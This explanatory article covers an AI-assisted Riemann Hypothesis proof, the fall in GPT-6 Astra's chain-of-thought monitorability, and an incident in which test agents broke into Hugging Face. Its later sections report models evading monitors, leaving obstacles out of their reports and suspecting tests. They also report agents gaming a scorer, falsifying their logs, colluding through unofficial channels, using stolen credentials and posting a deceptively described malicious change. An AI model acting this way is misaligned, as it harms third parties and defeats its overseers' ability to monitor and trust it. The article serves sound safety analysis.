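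Mathematicians want to know that a theorem is true, but they also hope that its proof will contain ideas they can use elsewhere. Conrad's complaint is that a file of 17 million lines gives them little help in finding such ideas. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, already asks contributors to declare how much of an AI-written text they understand.

The proof's length made the method look stranger than it was. Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then explained on 23 November that this was a joke. Volunteers who analysed the code found that the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of it. Much of the rest rebuilt established mathematics that Lean's library did not yet include, for the reason Oum gave in AlphaProof's case.

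On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, and the other has about 76,000, which is 99.6 per cent fewer than the original 17.4 million. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they replaced each definition with what it stands for, which produced one long, flat argument. They then looked for parts to simplify across the old file boundaries and put the result back into a structured form. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean code while the researchers directed and advised it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran the checkers on the compact version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*.

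Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for mathematicians, with help from several AI models. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, it presents the core argument in 15 steps and connects the primes with two kinds of objects that number theorists know well, elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by a very high power but cannot be very large. By the same principle, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size must be 0. By the end of November, nobody had completed an independent human review of the whole proof.

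### Was the method unlike a mathematician's?

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said he was fairly sure the Riemann Hypothesis would require either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between areas nobody had linked, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The evidence so far points to a new connection. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's, Rubinstein's steps use established subjects, and the earlier proof of the weaker hypothesis needed no new concepts. In Marr's terms, the representations and individual steps of the finished proof are largely human.

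Claude may have searched for the proof differently from how a mathematician would. A mathematician knows a few areas deeply and tries a few promising combinations of ideas. A language model has read about nearly all areas, can make thousands of attempts, and loses nothing by trying ideas that look absurd. Anyone who knows the theta lift could in principle repeat it a thousand times, but few people would have thought to. Similarly, AlphaGo's move 37 was a legal move that human players had ruled out by habit. But a finished proof reveals little about how it was found, since mathematicians also leave out their false starts. Researchers traced Claude's activations as it added 36 and 59, but nobody has done this for its work on the proof, so how closely its search resembled human thinking remains unknown.

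The human contribution makes this even harder to judge. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but he had chosen the approach. He also works for Anthropic and was praising its product, although giving Claude more credit leaves less for himself.

There may soon be a human proof to compare. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages after almost twelve years of work without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and said it takes a completely different approach. Masullo says it is not ready. If it holds up, comparing it with the human-machine team's proof would show how much proofs of the same theorem can vary, but one pair could not show which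 differences come from the machine.

Some mathematicians see a further limit, that AI solves problems but does not build the theories they come from. Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI paper that may be an exception, though critics say it should have cited earlier work, which would make it less original. Felin and Holweg could make a similar point, since people posed both the Riemann Hypothesis and Erdős's questions. But their stronger claim, that AI finds nothing new except by fluke, is hard to defend after a year of discoveries that survived checking. Those discoveries also refute the simple ceiling argument, because training on human work supplied the ideas but did not limit the results to what the people who produced it could do.

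Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly this would happen. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Professional forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another of the Millennium problems, the seven for which the Clay Institute offers a prize, would be solved by the end of 2026. Metaculus forecasts were for the 2040s in July and for 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their figures up to date. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 per cent.

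### Newer models that scored below older ones

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI, by contrast, considers the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a system might solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be partly right, because wedding planning has no equivalent of the software kernel that checks a formal proof.

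A test by Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues gives some support to the sceptics. Zenil objects that puzzles like Chollet's require a system to behave as a person would, and he wanted a measure of intelligence that doesn't use human intelligence as its standard. His test measures how well a model can find the rule behind some data, reconstruct what produced it, and predict what comes next. It is based on compression, or describing data more briefly. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 can be described as "the squares", which also predicts 36. A random sequence has no description shorter than itself, so even a perfect system could not predict it. Zenil defines superintelligence as finding every such rule without error, which no human can do.

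Some newer language models scored below older ones on this test. In an interview with Nautilus in June 2026, Zenil took this as a sign that developers tune their models for human-centred tests. This is plausible, but the scores alone are not enough to establish it, because training that improves a model at one kind of task can make it worse at others for many reasons. Yue and his colleagues similarly found that, after reinforcement learning, models could no longer solve some problems they had been able to solve before.

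Zenil doesn't think language models merely repeat what they have read. He said their success had moved him towards the view that pattern matching and more data can achieve a lot, and he called some of their recent proofs very creative. But he pointed out that the systems behind those proofs combine a language model with tools that follow explicit rules of logic, as he had long argued they should. A model that often guesses wrong can still find a proof if a checker rejects its errors, so his test and the mathematical record partly measure different things. Zenil describes the history of science as a history of compression, and by that standard the most interesting part of the Riemann work may be Claude's reduction to 76,000 lines.

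## GPT-6 Astra: reasoning that is not all written in words

Researchers have traced a language model's activations through a two-digit sum, but to learn how a model handled a long task, people usually read its chain of thought. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reveals less than those of earlier models. Some outside researchers suspected that this was due to *recurrent depth*, a design in which a model runs some of its layers more than once to produce a word.

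### Why the written steps are informative

Most language models are *transformers*, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer can also use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, so information moves only up the stack. The bottom layers can use a result from the top layers only after the model has written it as a token and read it back.

Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the stack has room for eight. The model then has to write at least four intermediate results before it can answer. It can do short reasoning silently, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59, but it has to write down some of the intermediate results when the reasoning is long.

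The text is also mostly readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, quotes an explanation from Brown-Cohen and others at Google DeepMind. A model first learns to write by predicting human text, so it should use words in its chain of thought with roughly the meanings people give them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, recommended monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. It warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers' design decisions could remove the opportunity to do it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

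### Reasons that models leave out

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 test of this in which Anthropic gave two models exam questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often gave false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

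Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava questioned this way of measuring faithfulness in a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For example, if a note beside a geography question suggests Lyon, the model may list facts that favour Lyon without mentioning the note, and those facts may have led it to its answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test by not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures.

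Their objection makes models look more faithful, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know about the hint. Similarly, a judge who gets a phone call from a friend of the defendant may write an opinion that sets out the reasoning he actually followed but doesn't mention the call.

*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes, a chain of thought needs to be monitorable, not necessarily faithful. Monitorability is how well an observer can use the chain of thought to tell relevant things about what the model is doing, such as whether its actions will cause harm. A chain of thought that omits many influences on a decision can still reveal that the model is about to delete somebody's files.

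### Going through the same layers twice

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains recurrent depth with the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small openly available model. Models of this kind are also called looped transformers. To write one token, Nanbeige does the following:

1. It converts the text so far into numbers.
2. It passes these through 22 layers, each with its own weights.
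3. It feeds the resulting activations back into the first layer and goes through the same 22 layers again.
4. It uses the final activations to choose the next token.

An ordinary transformer with 22 layers would skip the third step. Nanbeige produces no text between its two passes, just as an ordinary transformer with 44 layers produces none between its 22nd and 23rd layers. The loop adds more of the unwritten processing that every transformer does. The model can still produce a chain of thought, and it uses more computation for each word.

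The number of passes varies between designs. ByteDance's Ouro, for example, goes through 48 layers four times. The Universal Transformer of 2018 had a small trained component that could end the loop early for some tokens, so that more computation went to the tokens that needed it.

Estimates of how much computation loops save differ widely. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Raschka points out that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 layers once. The direct saving is in memory, because the looped model stores half as many layer weights.

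A loop can still save computation indirectly, by making a small model perform more like a larger one. Raschka describes a September 2026 paper, *SMELT*, that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of weights, computation per token and working memory. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well. This comparison is stricter, so its lower figures are probably a better guide to what a developer would gain.

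The extra passes seem to help with reasoning more than with memory. In a 2025 study that Raschka summarises, reusing layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems but barely changed how much information a model could store.

Some experimental designs, including Meta's COCONUT and the "full-bandwidth transformer", go much further than loops by carrying activations from one token's processing to the next. A result from the top layers can then return to the bottom layers without becoming a word, so the model can do even a long piece of reasoning without writing it out.

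### Measuring reasoning that leaves no text

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proposed a measure called *opaque serial depth*, which Redwood Research has defined more exactly. It is the longest chain of operations, each combining two numbers into one, that a system can carry out without passing through readable text. Redwood counts a model's output as readable if the model learned to produce it by predicting human material and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat its words as some other kind of data.

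Redwood also gives an approximate formula for the depth of an ordinary transformer. The table shows the result for an invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers to represent each token, and room for 131,072 tokens.

| How the invented model reasons | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| In text, with one pass through its layers per token | 5,160 |
| In text, with two passes per token | 10,320 |
| By passing on activations for 1,000 steps, without text | 5,160,000 |

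The figure in the first row doesn't depend on how much the model writes, because the count restarts at every written token. A looped model that uses 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model that uses 120 layers once, but a developer can add passes more easily than layers. Redwood found no openly available model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. Even many orders of magnitude of growth in ordinary transformers would increase their depth only slightly.

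Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its opaque serial depth before training starts. But the measure does not reflect most of what happens in training. For example, the depth would not change if ordinary reinforcement learning made the model's chain of thought illegible.

### The dispute over Astra's design

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to Kahn, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who called the design "potentially reckless" because reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans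 need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Several experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, said that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. They would have commercial reasons to, since loops can lower costs and hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy.

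Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was "confused". He said that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 position paper. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers make that report to the EU's AI Office.

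Pachocki's figure rules out a model that loops dozens of times, but it is compatible with one that goes through its layers twice, or with an ordinary transformer that has up to twice as many layers as GPT-4. Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra used loops, although OpenAI had not confirmed it. He doubted that the loops contributed much to its performance or obscured its reasoning.

Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. This is a weak claim, because the evidence could also fit other causes. Redwood's stronger point is that even doubling depth equals years of growth in ordinary models. In the 40-step example, doubling the number of steps that fit in the stack from eight to sixteen reduces the intermediate results the model has to write from four to two.

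### Harder to monitor, with better alignment scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths.

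Astra can also change its chain of thought on request much more reliably. OpenAI measures this *controllability* by telling a model how to write its reasoning, for example without a certain word, and counting how often it complies. High controllability is a bad sign for monitoring, because a chain of thought is less informative if the model can easily suppress parts of it.

In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that none complied more than 15.4 per cent of the time, which it called good news. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the later figures from Astra's system card, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

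| Model | Complied with instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

According to the same system card, Astra is better *aligned* than Sol, meaning it is more likely to act as its developers intend. It did better in tests of whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

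A model can become better behaved while also becoming harder to monitor, which makes the improvement harder to verify. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the apparent improvement could come from less revealing text. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

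Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The models wrote this in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The gap suggests that the models often recognised that test, but it does not show that they behaved better as a result. A model that writes down less of its reasoning may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

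### OpenAI's study of the causes

Pachocki had promised to explain why monitorability was falling. On 10 November OpenAI published a study that he co-wrote, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). According to Inc. Russia, it covered the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, through controllability and through how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought. A model that can solve a problem this way has less need to write anything that a monitor could read.

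They examined four possible influences on these measures.

| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that makes the model better at predicting text | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on data that models generated | Can increase controllability |

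These results partly support Pachocki's reply. Three of the four influences are unrelated to loops, so monitorability would probably have declined even if OpenAI had kept its old design. However, the study also lists architecture as a contributing cause. "Not contingent on architecture changes" is therefore true if it means that the decline would happen anyway, but many readers could have taken it to mean that design makes no difference, which is false.

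The history of OpenAI's models also suggests that pretraining matters. The company measures how well a model predicts text by its *log-perplexity*. This is calculated like Centaur's score, but from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of a text instead of to people's choices. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce important mathematical results, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 40 and 47 per cent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Astra's drop in monitorability came during that improvement.

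The effects of pretraining and architecture are hard to separate, though. In the *SMELT* comparison, looped models needed less computation to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. A developer could therefore lower a model's perplexity by adding loops, and both the loops and the lower perplexity would then appear to improve its silent reasoning.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is also more mixed than the table suggests. In OpenAI's March tests, controllability fell as models received more training after pretraining, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise it. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the model or on what the training rewards.

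OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in separate trials, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past a monitor. The rise from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent is therefore a warning about Astra's possible abilities, but weaker evidence of its actual behaviour. Even so, OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

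Developers have some choice about how fast this happens. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found in earlier work that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

By late November OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra had sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring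 to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he thinks monitors that see the model's text and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tried GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor. Exame reports that, in a simulated security exercise, the model reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when given only the actions, but 51 per cent when also given the full chain of thought.

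Nobody has explained this result, and OpenAI has not published how many records the test used. A written justification may have made some violations look reasonable. The institute also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, so the institute could not check this with another company's model. Other researchers, however, have found cases where reading the chain of thought helped a monitor catch problems that it missed when it saw only the actions.

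### Do capable models just need fewer written steps?

Raschka offers a less worrying explanation for Astra's shorter chains of thought. Astra may need fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy because it makes fewer mistakes that it has to go back and correct, just as a well-prepared student uses less scrap paper in a mathematics exam than a weaker one. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable than Luna for that reason.

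This probably explains part of the change, but it doesn't explain all of the system card's findings. If the only difference were that Astra is more concise, its chains of thought should be about as informative as Sol's of the same length, but at most lengths they were less informative. Skill at mathematics also doesn't obviously explain why a model would leave out incriminating information.

The evidence that Astra no longer reasons in human language is even weaker. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra still writes its chain of thought in words that people can read. Much smaller models can already add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. The November study suggests that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, whether or not they have loops.

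The two explanations have similar consequences for monitoring a model, because experts also leave out steps they no longer need to write. But an expert can usually explain those steps when asked, while a model may instead give a plausible account learned in training, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1.

Models should still write down more of their reasoning on difficult tasks. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the idea that a model has to write out a long chain of dependent steps. But this protection weakens as models learn to do more in a single pass, so a later model may not need a written chain of thought for a task that requires one today.

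Training might reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps a reader predict its output. They tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, one after training to shorten them and another after training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been degraded in this way. This suggests that a model can be capable and still have an informative chain of thought. It is less clear how well the method would work on a model that can solve the problem without writing anything, since it could learn to write an informative account without relying on it to reach the answer.

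## The agents that broke into Hugging Face: rules kept and rules broken

A student who knows that copying a classmate's exam is wrong doesn't need a separate rule against stealing the marking scheme. People extend rules to new situations this way, and an AI system that works for days without supervision has to do the same. An accident in July 2026 provides unusually detailed evidence of how some systems do it. OpenAI was testing *agents*, language models that can run commands and carry out long tasks, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

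### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a secret string, the *flag*. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible.

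OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep each one isolated. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. However, the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and on 8 July some began using it to leave each other messages. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

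Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained without solving the task. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

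METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's report describes the motive as a search for the answers. METR's account seems more likely because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agents used login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to gain administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copy private code and data.

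METR's conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain than its message counts. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, and it often adopted the agents' point of view.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. This was how OpenAI learned, about a week after the attack ended, what its models had done.

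Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier evidence. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and one had tried to find a missing file with somebody else's Hugging Face credential. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board, but they decided the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the package store, and staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

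An observer with all this evidence could have predicted that the agents would cooperate and look for a way out, because they had done both before. Even Hugging Face was a foreseeable target. The agents also described their plans openly in their chains of thought, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on other uses of its models.

### A limit on deceiving people

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warns that nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast. Forkast reports that his essay uses the incident as evidence. It says the agents kept to limits on *social engineering* (tricking people into giving access, for example by phoning a helpdesk and pretending to be a colleague) but took other actions far outside the scope of their task.

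This partly answers whether the AI would have socially engineered Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers, a question Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* raised in July. The agents apparently did not trick any staff, but we do not know that doing so would have been easiest, since they had found a technical way in and people can take days to answer a message. To show that the agents were following a rule, we would need cases where they considered tricking someone, expected it to work, and decided against it.

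The agents tried to deceive machines. At least 20 per cent of those METR studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries, apparently as small tests. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

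In at least one case, an agent used a stolen credential to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an inaccurate description that made the change sound harmless. Such descriptions are normally written for people, so if the agents had a limit on deceiving people, this agent probably broke it.

A human employee might divide the rules in a similar way, but few would do so here. Companies that hire people to test their security often let them attack the computers but forbid them to trick the staff. Many people also find it easier to wrong an institution through a computer than to lie to someone directly. But a security tester has the owner's permission. An employee without it who refused to lie to Hugging Face's staff would usually refuse to break into its systems too, because the company had not agreed to either and both would harm it.

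METR reports that the agents that took part recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent refused and called the activity malicious. So a model, like a person, can work out correctly what a rule implies in a new situation and still not act on it. Testing whether a model understands a rule therefore will not show whether the model will follow it.

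### Does wanting to pass explain it?

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the agents were trying to pass a test, and many cheated because they could not pass it honestly.

OpenAI's investigation found a more specific cause: training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by comparing its own version's output with that of a hidden original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no setting for this, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Such behaviour became more common over at least one of the training runs that produced the research model.

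The same explanation could account for the agents' apparent limit on social engineering. If their training tasks rarely included a person worth tricking, reinforcement learning would have had little chance to reward deceiving people. The limit might then reflect only which kinds of cheating had been rewarded before, rather than a principle about how to treat people.

Some agents gave up their own chances of passing, so wanting to pass does not explain everything the agents did. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded others that had almost used up their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but produce information for the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to unofficial channels. The models seem to have learned something like "help other agents" where OpenAI intended "help the agents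 you are assigned to work with".

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model and had the same dispositions, so their decisions were less independent than those of several hundred people would be. Their agreement is therefore less surprising than if 90 per cent of a company's employees had joined a burglary, which would lead us to look for an extraordinary pressure on them.

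Gizmodo writes that agents in a large group start to look "eerily human", and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the incident as the rise of successive AI civilisations. In an article republished by the Brussels university VUB, the professor Ann Dooms criticises this human-centred framing. The writer Venkatesh Rao contrasts the civilisation story with the view of security sceptics, who point to poorly isolated software and exposed credentials. These explanations are compatible, since weak security explains how the agents could break in but not why they tried.

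### An alien mind, a character, or something behind it

Pachocki distinguishes two aims of training. *Goal alignment* means that an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given. *Value alignment* means that it can apply high-level principles sensibly when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or its situation is unfamiliar. He regards generalisation as the fundamental problem. People learn principles with evolved brains, in bodies and among other people, while a language model learns them from text and rewards. In his view, we can't assume that a mind produced so differently will extend human principles as we do, even if it behaves well in every familiar case.

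The *persona selection model*, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out in 2026 and Pierucci and colleagues summarise, gives more reason for optimism. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters in order to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The assistant's beliefs, goals and habits can then be described in roughly human terms, so human psychology should predict much of what it does. The account requires the network to simulate a character, but not to compute decisions by the steps a human brain uses.

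The same paper describes a competing view, called the *Shoggoth* view after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the underlying model is itself an agent and only plays the assistant, as an actor plays a role. Its goals could be "alien or inscrutable", and the assistant's good manners would reveal little about them.

The incident does not clearly favour any of these accounts. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but a model trained on human text would probably use such language whichever account is right. The apparent limit on social engineering is more informative. Researchers have found that training a model to write bad code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, as if it had inferred that it was playing a bad person. If rewarding break-ins had selected a generally unscrupulous character in the same way, that character should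 have been willing to trick people too. A defender of the persona model could reply that training had selected someone who respects people but enjoys outwitting machines. That is plausible, but it is too easy to pick a character that fits after seeing what the agents did.

A better test would derive a prediction from each account in advance. For example, researchers could give agents an impossible task in a sealed simulation and vary how they could cheat. In one version, the agent finds a password that someone published by mistake. In another, that person has added a note asking people not to use it. They could also change something that no person would think morally relevant, such as the type of file that contains the password. An agent that generalises as people do should be less likely to use the password when it sees the note, and the file type should make no difference.

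| Account | What it predicts in new situations | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that training rewarded | The agent cheats in ways that paid off before | Removing one reward stops one kind of cheating and leaves the others |
| Persona selection | The agent does what a recognisable kind of person would do | Consent and harm affect its choices, and a change in one trait spreads to related traits |
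| An agent behind the character | The agent serves goals of its own | The same goal guides the model whichever character it plays |
| Pachocki's warning | Its application of human principles may diverge from ours | Details irrelevant to people change what it treats as forbidden |

These accounts can overlap, since a rewarded habit could be part of a character. Pachocki's warning is compatible with any of the others because it is about what we can justifiably assume, not what is inside the model.

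When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This doesn't settle the matter, because the new instructions might have brought out a more careful character or set off a different habit, or an agent behind the character might have behaved better because the situation looked different.

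Looking inside the model could help researchers tell these possibilities apart. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can locate an internal representation, alter it and measure the effect on behaviour even if no human concept describes what it represents. Researchers could therefore test whether part of the network responds differently to forbidden and permitted actions before they can say what distinction it draws.

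### How human-like does a safe AI have to be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that strange motives would be fatal in a sufficiently powerful AI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, summarised their argument in a talk in December 2025:

1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange motives that happened to lead to good scores in training.
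2. What such a system wants most is a world that people would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. If anyone builds a superintelligent system with current methods, it will therefore take over and create a worthless world.

Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible but uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive. A language model learns human concepts such as goodness from text before developers train it to behave well, so that training has concepts it could turn into motives.

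Carlsmith's main objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the motives are strange. In the argument, any imperfection in an AI's values is fatal, which makes sense only if the AI will have unlimited power and pursue those values as hard as possible. He would not trust a human in that position either. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely and don't resist correction or shutdown. Such a system might also refuse an immoral order, as a conscientious objector does, without trying to stop people from retraining it.

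On this view, a safe AI must behave acceptably in the situations it will actually meet, but it does not need human motives. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which labels most new photographs correctly even though adversarial examples can fool it. Anyone who argues that strange motives lead to disaster has to show that the system will go wrong in the situations that matter, and in a way that gives it dangerous power. Carlsmith thinks the book does not establish this.

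A questioner at the talk objected that a capable AI searches for unusual options, and the more it searches, the more likely it is to find one where its judgement differs from ours. Similarly, KataGo's weakness rarely mattered until an opponent searched for it. Carlsmith agreed that intense search makes generalisation more worrying. He hopes that an AI can treat rules as a filter on its actions, as an honest person does who won't lie even if one lie today would prevent five tomorrow, rather than calculating how to minimise lies.

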